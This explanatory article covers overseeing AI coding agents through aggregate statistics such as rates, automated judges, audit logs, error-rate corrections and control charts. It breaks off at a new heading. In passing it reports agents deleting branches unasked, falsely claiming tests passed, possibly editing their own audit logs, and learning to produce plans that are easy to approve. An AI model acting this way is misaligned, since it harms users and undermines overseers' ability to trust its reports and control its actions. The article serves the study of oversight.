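# Overseeing AI systems through aggregate behaviour statistics instead of individual actions

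## What is aggregate oversight of AI behaviour, and what does it replace?

In aggregate oversight of AI behaviour, people supervise an AI system by watching statistics computed over many of its actions, and examine single cases only when a statistic gives them a reason to. It developed around AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, calling other software and sending messages. In the older method, item review, a person reads one step, or the record of one task, and judges whether it was acceptable. Item review suits systems that produce little output, but agents produce a lot. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that the code autonomous systems produce quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. The technology news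 site The Decoder reported that human code review has become the bottleneck at the AI developer Anthropic.

A hypothetical company has coding agents that carry out two million actions a day across 40,000 tasks. (All figures for this company are illustrative.) An action is one step, such as a command, a file edit or a reply. A trajectory is the full record of one task or session, with its actions in order, so the average trajectory here has 50 actions.

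An item reviewer opens one of these trajectories, in which an engineer has asked the agent to clean up old branches, the parallel copies of the code where people keep unfinished work. The agent has listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete every match. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this example, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. The reviewer can see that the request was vague, that the deletion is hard to undo, and that the engineer may have meant only the copies on her own machine. But the reviewer cannot tell from the record whether this was the only such deletion that day or one of a hundred.

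A colleague who monitors statistics sees a chart instead of the engineer's request. For a month, the share of trajectories with an unrequested deletion has been near 0.1%, or about 40 a day. Yesterday it was 0.25%, or 100. She splits the 100 by model version and finds 70 among the 8,000 trajectories from a new version and 30 among the 32,000 from the old one. The difference gives her a reason to read individual trajectories, so she opens ten of the 70.

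Her chart depends on components that the item reviewer doesn't need. The company's software writes every action to an audit log, the stored record from which people compute statistics and reconstruct cases. An automated judge, which may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions, labels whether each trajectory contains an unrequested deletion. The quiet month serves as the baseline, the rate or distribution against which she compares current behaviour. The company could also have set up an alert, a signal that brings a case or a statistic to a person's attention, to message her on any day the rate exceeded 0.2%.

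### Four instruments

The simplest tool is a rate charted on a dashboard over time, which is the number of times an event happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports several. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session with Claude Code, its coding agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, a trend that no single session could have revealed. The figure alone does not explain the fall, since staff also intervene less when they stop paying attention. But Anthropic adds that the agent's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the explanation that it needed less help. The choice of denominator also matters. For a separate part of the study, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent)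 from its customers' traffic, so an agent that makes hundreds of small calls counts for more in the results than one that finishes in three. As a result, a rate per action and a rate per trajectory can move in opposite directions.

Distribution comparison looks for behaviours that are over-represented in one group relative to another. The groups may be models, versions, task types or ways of working. In the customer traffic, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review. Where users had approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Under auto mode, where an automated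 check approves actions instead, the share was 2.4%. The difference may not be due to auto mode, because the two groups may differ in other ways, for example if people keep manual approval for their riskier work. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so neither gives the frequency of harm among sessions in general.

An anomaly alert spares people from watching the chart, because software notifies someone when a condition fixed in advance is met. In auto mode, Anthropic explains, an agent normally tries another route when the automated check blocks an action, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. A single block may be a false alarm, but a run of them suggests that the agent keeps trying to get something it was not given. An alert can also rest on a figure for the whole company, like the 0.2% rule above. Foster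 (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, a conceptual paper without measurements, connects the problem to alarm management in older kinds of supervisory control: with hundreds of agents running, the supervisor has to decide which deserve scrutiny, and every interruption uses attention that another case may have needed more.

Audit logs help people investigate a question they already have. After the branch deletions, an investigator can search months of logs for every command of the same form and find out when the problem began. Anthropic built a test set of 52 real overeager actions partly through this kind of hindsight, using sessions in which an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it later. The log has to contain the raw actions, not just the agent's account of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh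 and Passi, 2026) recommends checking agents' summaries against the raw log because the two can differ. The log must also preserve the links between actions. Anthropic cannot reliably join its customers' separate requests into sessions, so in that traffic it can count actions but cannot reconstruct trajectories. Searching a log also happens too late to prevent the damage, and finding the deleted branches does not restore them.

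### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. With a person in the loop, the agent stops before an action and waits for approval. This is the version most users of coding agents know, but Mitchell and colleagues use the term more widely, for any arrangement in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. A person on the loop watches the agent as it acts without waiting for approval, and steps in when something looks wrong.

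As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about the 750th session. Over a similar span, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. That may be right, but interruptions are an imprecise measure of how closely users are watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, hanging or excessive.

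A person can be on the loop and still oversee individual trajectories. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional piece, describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to, though he reviews each item when the work touches other teams. He is on the loop for most of the day, but he still looks at a trajectory when he checks in. This wouldn't work with 40,000 trajectories a day, because nobody would know which ones to check. At that scale, being on the loop becomes aggregate oversight, in which the person can still intervene but watches statistics instead of trajectories.

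### A measuring instrument in place of a reader

Single actions are still examined under aggregate oversight. In the illustrative company, an automated judge read and labelled all 40,000 trajectories. The person at the dashboard has moved from judging behaviour herself to trusting those labels, so the value of her statistics depends on how well the automated judge works.

The judge inside auto mode is one of the few for which a company has published error rates. It is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's own explanations, so that they cannot persuade the judge to approve something. It also withholds the results that tools return, since those may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, then a slower pass reasons about whatever the first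 one flagged. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% (about nine) of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but mistook an earlier remark by the user for permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

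A judge can also give different verdicts on the same case. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, repeatedly ran the same test cases through its own classifier to find ones that the classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. A split of six to four usually meant that the written policy was too vague. A rate calculated from such verdicts will vary slightly even when the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. The overseer also can't always check the labels against the underlying data. In its study of customer traffic, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, score the risk and autonomy of each tool call. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they validated the scores against internal data where they could.

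So the woman who watches the chart has two possible explanations for her 70 flagged trajectories. The new version may delete more than it should, or it may word its commands in a way that the judge is more likely to flag. The chart would look the same either way, so she does item review by reading ten of the trajectories.

### How item review fails

Evidence indicates that people often judge single actions badly. If they judged them well, there would be little reason to accept an instrument with a 17% miss rate.

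Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. Most prompts concern routine, harmless commands, so this rate is little evidence of whether users are paying attention. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they can be critical when a question seems worth answering. To separate easy cases from inattention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

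These differences are large, but the company was about to make auto mode its default and had an interest in finding them. The testers worked in a special environment with none of their own code at stake, which may well have made them careless. The experiment also compared a person with an automated judge, each looking at one command at a time, so it did not test oversight through aggregate statistics.

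Mitchell and colleagues, two of them at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, offer an explanation of why people perform so poorly, and it reflects badly on the design of agents. A user has to get her own work done while also supervising the agent that does it. She is asked to approve prompt after prompt, nearly all of them harmless, and stops paying close attention to what she approves, which is known as approval fatigue. Known biases make it worse. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view.

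The second half of their argument concerns skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared at the rare moments when they are needed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents reproduce this problem, and that overseeing them erodes the skills oversight requires. They add a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval, so when tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, agents can learn to produce more of them.

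The paper argues for a position and reviews other people's research, but reports no experiment of its own. Some of the work it cites is early, such as a measurement of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. To the objection that skills will adapt, as they did to search engines, the paper answers that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. It partly accepts that better tools, such as richer audit logs, would help, but logs and explanations still need a reader with the skill and attention to use them, and no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. The remedies it proposes are mostly meant to keep reviewers attentive. They are breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and a duty to write down one's own view before seeing the agent's. Some of the remedies are themselves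 aggregate statistics about the overseer. A company can track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or it can plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch, which is close to what Anthropic did with its testers.

If skill decays without practice, the irony of automation would apply more strongly to someone who reads ten trajectories a day than to someone who reads a hundred, so none of this supports using dashboards.

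Fatigue and bias may lead reviewers to stop trying, but a laboratory study from October 2026 found that people who do try may fail as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each, to be done with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning a violated requirement or mishandled edge case that the checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

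One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a sensible-sounding test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable outcome. They did some checking beyond the compulsory kind in 65 of the 71, but in 23 of those it stayed generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. According to the paper, people ran tests and inspected outputs without ever producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. That is mostly right for the 43 failed tasks, since no such evidence appeared in 34 of them, but it is too strong for the whole study, because people did produce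 the evidence in 35 of the 71 tasks. In five of the failed tasks they misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but did not manage to repair it. Confidence did not indicate success, since participants rated theirs at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failed tasks.

Experience helped, as self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Results varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The finding that matters most for item review at scale also has the weakest support. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, and only six people were in that second group. If the pattern holds, a single success is enough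 to make a reviewer inattentive again, and an agent's reviewer sees long runs of successes.

Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any form of statistical oversight, and their data give little reason to assume it would have done better. Every silent defect passed the supplied checks, so a dashboard showing the share of tasks with passing checks would have counted all 71 as successes. A chart of the participants' confidence would have looked nearly as good. Participants did spend longer on tasks where they dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 where they did not. But the researchers could establish that only because they had planted the defects and knew which programs were wrong.

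## How is a stream of AI actions turned into a rate that can be trusted?

A company overseeing live agents has no answer key, as researchers who plant defects do, so it has to estimate how often the agents misbehave from its logs, an automated judge and a limited number of human verdicts. Online platforms have long had the same problem with posts and videos, and epidemiologists had it even earlier, when they estimated how common a disease was from an imperfect test. Overseers of agents can borrow most of their method from these two fields.

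### What the log has to contain

A rate can cover only the behaviour that is logged. *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, the title of a guidance page from the American research institute RAND, is a fair summary of what to record. Besides the links between actions, an overseer needs the time of each action and the version of the agent that took it, because she cannot later split a rate by details missing from the log.

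Suppose the company in our example, whose figures are all illustrative, wants to know how often its agents tell users that tests passed without having run them. Of its 40,000 daily trajectories, 800 leave no usable log, because sessions crash or because a team runs its agents on a server that isn't connected to the logging system. If 98 of the 39,200 logged trajectories contain a false test report, the rate over all 40,000 is about 0.25% if none of the missing trajectories contain one, and 2.2% if all of them do. Both extremes are unlikely, but crashed sessions are not a random sample, and reading the logged trajectories more carefully won't narrow the range. The company can at least measure how many trajectories are missing by comparing the number of tasks its scheduler started with the number of trajectories in the log.

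Logging can also reveal gaps within a trajectory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long technical review, describes a design in which the system records its intent before an action that affects the outside world and records completion afterwards. The design is meant to let a replacement agent retry safely after a crash, but it also helps an overseer, because an intent entry with no matching completion marks an action that may or may not have happened.

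An agent with broad permissions may be able to alter its own log. The Australian Government's technical standard for AI in its agencies advises close monitoring of whether agents barred from deleting emails, audit logs or datasets comply. The same log can't reliably show this, because an agent that can delete entries can also delete the record of having done so. It is safer for the software that executes the tool calls to write the log to a store that the agent's account cannot edit. An instruction to leave the log alone is a weak substitute. Discussing an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and the data needed to recover it, Jarmak argues that the possible damage depends on what the agent is able to do, which a warning in the prompt does not change.

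Entries can also disappear between the log and the chart. Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022) sets out an assessment of the company's published content-moderation figures that covers how data is collected, moved between systems and aggregated, as well as the tools that store it. Overseers of AI agents would need similar checks, since a filter that silently drops very long trajectories lowers a rate as much as an agent that deletes them.

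### Choosing the unit

The choice of denominator can change the size of a rate as well as its trend. If 100 trajectories contain one false test report each, the rate is 0.25% of the company's trajectories but 0.005% of its two million actions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user rate is seven times the message rate in the first case and five times in the second, so no fixed factor converts one into the other.

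Platforms often count views, because a violating video matters more when more people watch it. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's Violative View Rate as the estimated share of views that go to videos that break the site's rules. For an agent, the natural unit is usually the trajectory, since it corresponds to a task that somebody wanted done. A rate per user better shows how many people a fault has reached, and a count of days with at least one incident suits faults so serious that even a single incident is unacceptable.

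The unit also changes how accurate the judge appears to be. Anthropic's auto mode judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. If the errors were independent, about 18% of harmless 50-call trajectories would contain at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in certain kinds of task, which would lower that figure. A company that reports rates per trajectory therefore has to measure the judge's errors per trajectory.

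### Defining the violation

It can be hard to decide whether a test report is false, for example when an agent runs half the tests and writes that everything looks good. The company needs a written rule that covers cases like this, and people who apply it in the same way. Even experts can disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's responses to people in distress as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Meta sometimes has two people label the same item and brings in a third if they disagree, which produces a single label but does not make a vague rule clearer.

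When violations are rare, the agreement rate can also overstate how reliable graders are. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders assess 100 items, both passing 85, both failing 5 and disagreeing on 10. They agree on 90%, but two graders who each passed 90% of items at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is therefore only about 0.44. Two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, even if neither can recognise a failure.

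An official list of metrics can leave much of this work undone, as the Australian standard shows. It requires agencies to monitor agents continuously and suggests thirteen things to monitor. It also recommends a "control tower", a central layer with dashboards for all an agency's agents. Some items on the list can be counted with almost no further definition. Computers already meter processor load, token use (the amount of text a model reads and writes) and delays, and the log contains an error message for each failed tool call. If the agency has written an agent's permissions as rules that software can check, it can also count changes to those permissions and attempts to act outside them.

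Other items name a concern without defining what counts as an instance. Goal drift, unexpected behaviour, misuse of tools and conflict between agents all need a definition and a judge before anyone can chart them. Counting unexpected behaviour also requires a record of what people expected. The advice to monitor sequences of actions, and interactions between agents, tools and memory, mostly describes data to collect rather than events to count. One item, allocating monitoring duties so that they do not overlap, concerns the overseers rather than the agents. An agency that charted only what it could count immediately would learn a lot about the health of its machines and something about permissions, but little about whether its agents were doing what people had asked.

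### What the judge adds to the count

A judge can miss violations and flag harmless items. Its sensitivity is the share of violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless items it leaves unflagged. Suppose the company's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and that 101 of the day's 40,000 trajectories contain a false test report. The judge flags 81 of them. It also flags 1% of the 39,899 harmless trajectories, which adds 399. The dashboard therefore shows 480 flagged trajectories, or 1.2%. That is nearly five times the true rate, and only about one flag in six is correct.

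OpenAI compares its detection problem to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this problem, since a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.75% of the company's trajectories. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly warns that a judge grading answers looks accurate if it accepts nearly everything and most answers are correct.

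The judge can also change while the agents stay the same. Many judges are language models, and when a supplier updates the model, both error rates may change. If the specificity of the company's judge fell from 99% to 98.5%, the flagged rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.7% with no change in the agents' behaviour. To guard against this, the company can keep the same version of the judge for as long as possible, then run the old and new judges on the same stored trajectories before it switches. It should also test the new judge on its human-labelled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that practitioners' guides already recommend this test.

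Changes in measurement methods are a practical concern for long-running series. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was beginning to use AI tools to help measure how much violating content people see, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the figures jump in those reports, readers will need to know how much of the change comes from the new tools. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

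### Checking flagged and unflagged cases

To find out how accurate the judge is, people have to check its work, including the items it did not flag. For example, Facebook (2021) reported that its systems had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before a user reported it. The company acknowledged that this figure, called the proactive rate, does not account for posts that nobody caught. For those it relied on prevalence, the share of all content views that were of violating content.

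Reviewers have to draw cases at random, because the cases that look interesting may not represent the rest. Some trajectories can have a higher chance of being drawn than others, as long as the company knows those chances. Suppose reviewers read a random half of the 480 flagged trajectories and a random one in twenty of the 39,520 unflagged ones, 2,216 in all. Each violation they confirm then counts as two if it was flagged and twenty if it wasn't. If they confirm 40 flagged violations and one unflagged violation, they estimate 80 + 20 = 100 violations, a rate of 0.25%, and put the judge's sensitivity at 80%.

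The estimates depend heavily on that single unflagged case. The day's traffic contains about 20 missed violations, so reviewers who read one unflagged trajectory in twenty have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none of them. They would then estimate a rate of 0.20% and a sensitivity of 100%, whereas finding two would give 0.30% and 67%. Jarmak describes the same difficulty in a sample of 100 items with only two defects, where missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

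Even so, the flags make the estimate more precise for the same amount of review. On these numbers, its 95% margin is roughly 0.10 percentage points either way, about half what 2,216 verdicts would give if reviewers drew trajectories without regard to the flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a content-safety system built on the same principle. The system samples views every day, giving risky or widely seen content a greater chance of selection while keeping the estimate unbiased. A language model then labels the sample, and its labelling is checked against a set of cases with trusted labels. Using a model makes daily measurement affordable, but its errors again affect the estimate.

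### Correcting the flagged rate

A company can't collect 2,216 human verdicts for every behaviour on every day. It can instead measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct the flagged rates that follow. The flagged rate is made up of true violations the judge caught and harmless items it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

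Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. For the company, the corrected rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.79, or about 0.25%.

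The answer depends heavily on the specificity, as the same calculation shows with the flagged rate held at 1.2% and the sensitivity at 80%:

| Specificity | Corrected rate | Trajectories per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 0.51% | 202 |
| 99.1% | 0.38% | 152 |
| 99.0% | 0.25% | 101 |
| 98.9% | 0.13% | 51 |
| 98.8% | 0% | 0 |

At a specificity of 98.7%, the formula gives an impossible negative rate. Changing the sensitivity matters far less, with 70% giving a rate of 0.29% and 90% giving 0.22%. Specificity matters more because nearly all the trajectories are harmless. Changing it by a tenth of a percentage point changes the expected number of false alarms by about 40 a day, half as many as the 81 violations the judge correctly caught. The formula subtracts an expected 1% of false alarms from a flagged rate of 1.2%, and a small error in either number is large compared with the remaining 0.2%.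 If half of all trajectories were violations, the same error in specificity would be tiny compared with the estimated rate.

Few companies could measure specificity that precisely. Reviewers would have to check about 38,000 harmless trajectories, almost a full day's traffic, to know that it is 99%, give or take 0.1 points. If they checked 2,000 harmless trajectories and 100 violations, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give would put a margin of about 0.57 points on the 0.25%, so the true rate could be anything from zero to roughly 0.8%. Labelling more trajectories automatically would not help much. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains, extra automated judgments reduce the uncertainty in the flagged rate but not in the judge's measured error rates.

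The correction works when its conditions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 human-labelled ones, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. Intervals based on the raw judgments almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also examined when the method beats ignoring the judge and using all the human labels on a plain random sample. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

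Rare violations are harder still, because the judge helps most when about half the items are positive. By the same formulas, the illustrative company would need about six and a half times as many human labels to correct for the judge's errors as to get equal precision from a plain random sample. With a sensitivity of 80%, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.88% before the correction took fewer labels than the random sample.

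Reusing old error rates is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the true rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler, of the job site Indeed, tested whether they stay the same when the judge grades a different model. He scored each judge by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one, so a useless judge gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparison in biology that used one set of error rates for both models could give a confident result in the wrong direction. In mathematics, the differences in judge scores between the models could have been due to chance.

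Exam answers are very different from agent logs, and most judges in use should do better than 0.09. But the experiment also applies to the overseer in the earlier example, who compared flagged trajectories from a new and an old version of the agent. If she corrected both counts with error rates measured on the old version, she would be assuming that the judge is equally accurate on both, which is what she wanted to find out. She needs a fresh sample from each version. The flagged rate still helps her steer reviewers towards likely cases each day, but a recent random sample is better evidence of the true rate of a rare violation than a flagged rate corrected with old error rates.

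### Sample size and the published figure

People often assume that a busier system needs a bigger sample. For a random sample of n items from a total of N, with a rate p, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

The total appears only in the second factor, which is close to 1 whenever the sample is a small part of the traffic. The factor is 0.975 for 2,000 items out of 40,000 and 0.9995 for 2,000 out of two million, so increasing the traffic fiftyfold widens the margin by about 2.5%. Each draw gives as much information about the mix in an enormous pool as in a large one, provided every part of the pool can be drawn.

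The precision of an estimated violation rate depends mainly on how many violations the sample contains. If human reviewers check 2,000 random trajectories and find 10 violations, the estimate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.24% to 0.92%, so the true rate could be half the estimate or nearly twice it. Halving the width of the interval would take about 8,000 trajectories. If the reviewers found no violations in 2,000, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.15%. For violations that users rarely see, Meta has this problem and publishes an upper limit instead of an estimate.

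Such an interval covers only sampling error, which Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology* calls the luck of the draw. It does not account for missing logs, reviewers' mistakes or a change of judge. A company that publishes a rate should therefore also give the unit, the sample size, the share of activity without logs and the version of the judge. OpenAI published its figures for rare conversations without intervals, though it clearly warned that they might change materially and noted that small differences in method can affect them significantly.

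### What practitioners say they lack

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many organisations are some way from having such a pipeline. The report is from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is also known as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal experts, one for outside experts and a larger one for a consortium. The listed attendances add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250.

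The researchers sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether it provides a consistent service. Human factors monitoring looks at how people and the system interact, and security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse. The other two categories cover compliance with laws and rules, and large-scale impacts on people. The company's rate of false test reports would probably belong under functionality, though Rao and colleagues accept that the categories overlap.

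They place logging under operational monitoring, which received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers. The main complaint there was fragmentation. When agents run across many machines, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all of them at one moment, and each machine may keep its own log. Some activity never reaches an organisation's logs because staff use AI tools through personal accounts. Fuller logs may also contain personal data that the organisation cannot freely share.

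Participants said they lacked good sets of cases with known correct labels, which an organisation needs to check a judge. One of the reviewed papers adds that such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is plentiful. Anyone working down the Australian list would be prone to it. One participant said that recording the uncertainty in monitoring results was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

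These opinions come from NIST staff's notes on what invited participants and members of NIST's consortium said. They show that practitioners run into these problems, but not how many organisations have them. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents. Participants also asked how to set baselines and how far a figure can move from its baseline before someone should act.

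## How does an overseer tell a real change from noise?

Around 1920, Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, needed to know how far a figure can move before someone should act. It had learned that adjusting a manufacturing process after every departure from the average could make the results more variable. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008) recounts that the company gave the problem to the physicist Walter Shewhart. In 1924 he devised the control chart, a plot of a rate over time with limits that chance alone rarely crosses. People look for a cause when a point falls outside the limits and otherwise leave the process alone.

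Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, used handwriting to illustrate how a process varies. Someone who writes the letter *a* repeatedly can't make every one identical, but her letters stay within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. He called a process controlled when past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. Variation inside the limits comes from chance causes, while a point outside them suggests an assignable cause, which someone can find and remove. For an overseer of agents, the requests that users happen to make on a given day are a chance cause, and a new model version that deletes branches too readily is an assignable one.

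### Three-sigma limits

For a daily rate, Shewhart put the limits three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the average:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the baseline rate and n is the number of items a day. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical distance between one day's rate and the average.

Suppose one team in the illustrative company runs agents that take 50,000 actions a day, and 0.2% of those actions break a rule. Suppose too that the judge makes no mistakes, so the counts need no correction, and that each action is equally likely to break a rule, regardless of what the others do. The team then averages 100 violations a day with a standard deviation of about 10, so the limits are 70 and 130.

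If the rate jumps to 0.3%, the average daily count becomes 150, and the first day's count has a 95% chance of exceeding 130. A rise to 0.22% is much harder to detect, because the average is then only 110 and the count exceeds 130 on just 2.8% of days. The overseer waits 36 days on average for an alarm, and by then the agents have committed about 360 more violations than they would have at the old rate. Standard tables put the wait at 44 days because they assume that the daily spread doesn't grow with the rate. If a count of exactly 130 also triggers an alarm, the wait falls to 29 days, so the exact number is only a rough guide.

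Shewhart chose three-sigma limits because he had found from experience in industry that they roughly balanced the cost of searching for causes that don't exist against the cost of missing ones that do. He put false alarms at about three in 1,000 points, or roughly one a year on a daily chart. An overseer of agents may need a different balance. With two-sigma limits, at 80 and 120, she would notice the rise to 0.22% in about six days but also have a false alarm about every 25 days.

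### Adding up small differences

A control chart treats each day separately, so ten slightly high days in a row count for nothing. The cumulative-sum chart, which the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* credits to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, keeps a running total instead:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − μ − kσ), with an alarm when S exceeds hσ

Here x is today's count, μ is the baseline average and σ is the standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting k to half the size of the shift, in standard deviations, that people want to detect quickly. It sets h to 5. To detect ten extra violations a day, the team's overseer subtracts 105 from each count, adds the result to the total, and replaces any negative total with zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes 50. An illustrative run might look like this:

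| Day | Violations | Minus 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 115 | +10 | 13 |
| 3 | 97 | −8 | 5 |
| 4 | 121 | +16 | 21 |
| 5 | 112 | +7 | 28 |
| 6 | 104 | −1 | 27 |
| 7 | 118 | +13 | 40 |
| 8 | 109 | +4 | 44 |
| 9 | 125 | +20 | 64 |

The alarm goes off on day nine, although no single day crosses 130. The total also gives an estimate of the new average, 105 + 64/9, or about 112 violations a day. The last day the total was zero suggests when the change began.

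At 110 violations a day, the total grows by five a day on average, so it takes about ten days to pass 50. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives 10.4 days, compared with 44 for a control chart under the same assumptions of normally distributed counts and constant spread. The cumulative sum also gives fewer false alarms, even with a second total to detect falls. They come every 465 days on average, compared with every 370 for the control chart. But the cumulative sum is slower to show a large jump. The first day at 150 adds only about 45, so the alarm usually comes on the second day. People therefore often run both charts.

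To detect small shifts, Shewhart looked for runs, such as seven days in a row above the average. If each day is equally likely to fall above or below the average, seven in a row on one side will occur by chance about once every 127 days. Adding that rule to a three-sigma chart would raise false alarms from about one a year to about four.

Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI in medicine. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to set statistical limits on the performance of clinical models and treat a breach as a sign of a special cause. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation feasibility study, cites Prathapan and colleagues, who used cumulative-sum charts to track a clinical AI's performance. It also notes that few recent reports describe monitoring in actual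 operation. The case for using these charts on agents therefore rests mostly on a century of use in factories and on calculations like those above, which depend on assumptions that agents often violate.

### Correlated actions

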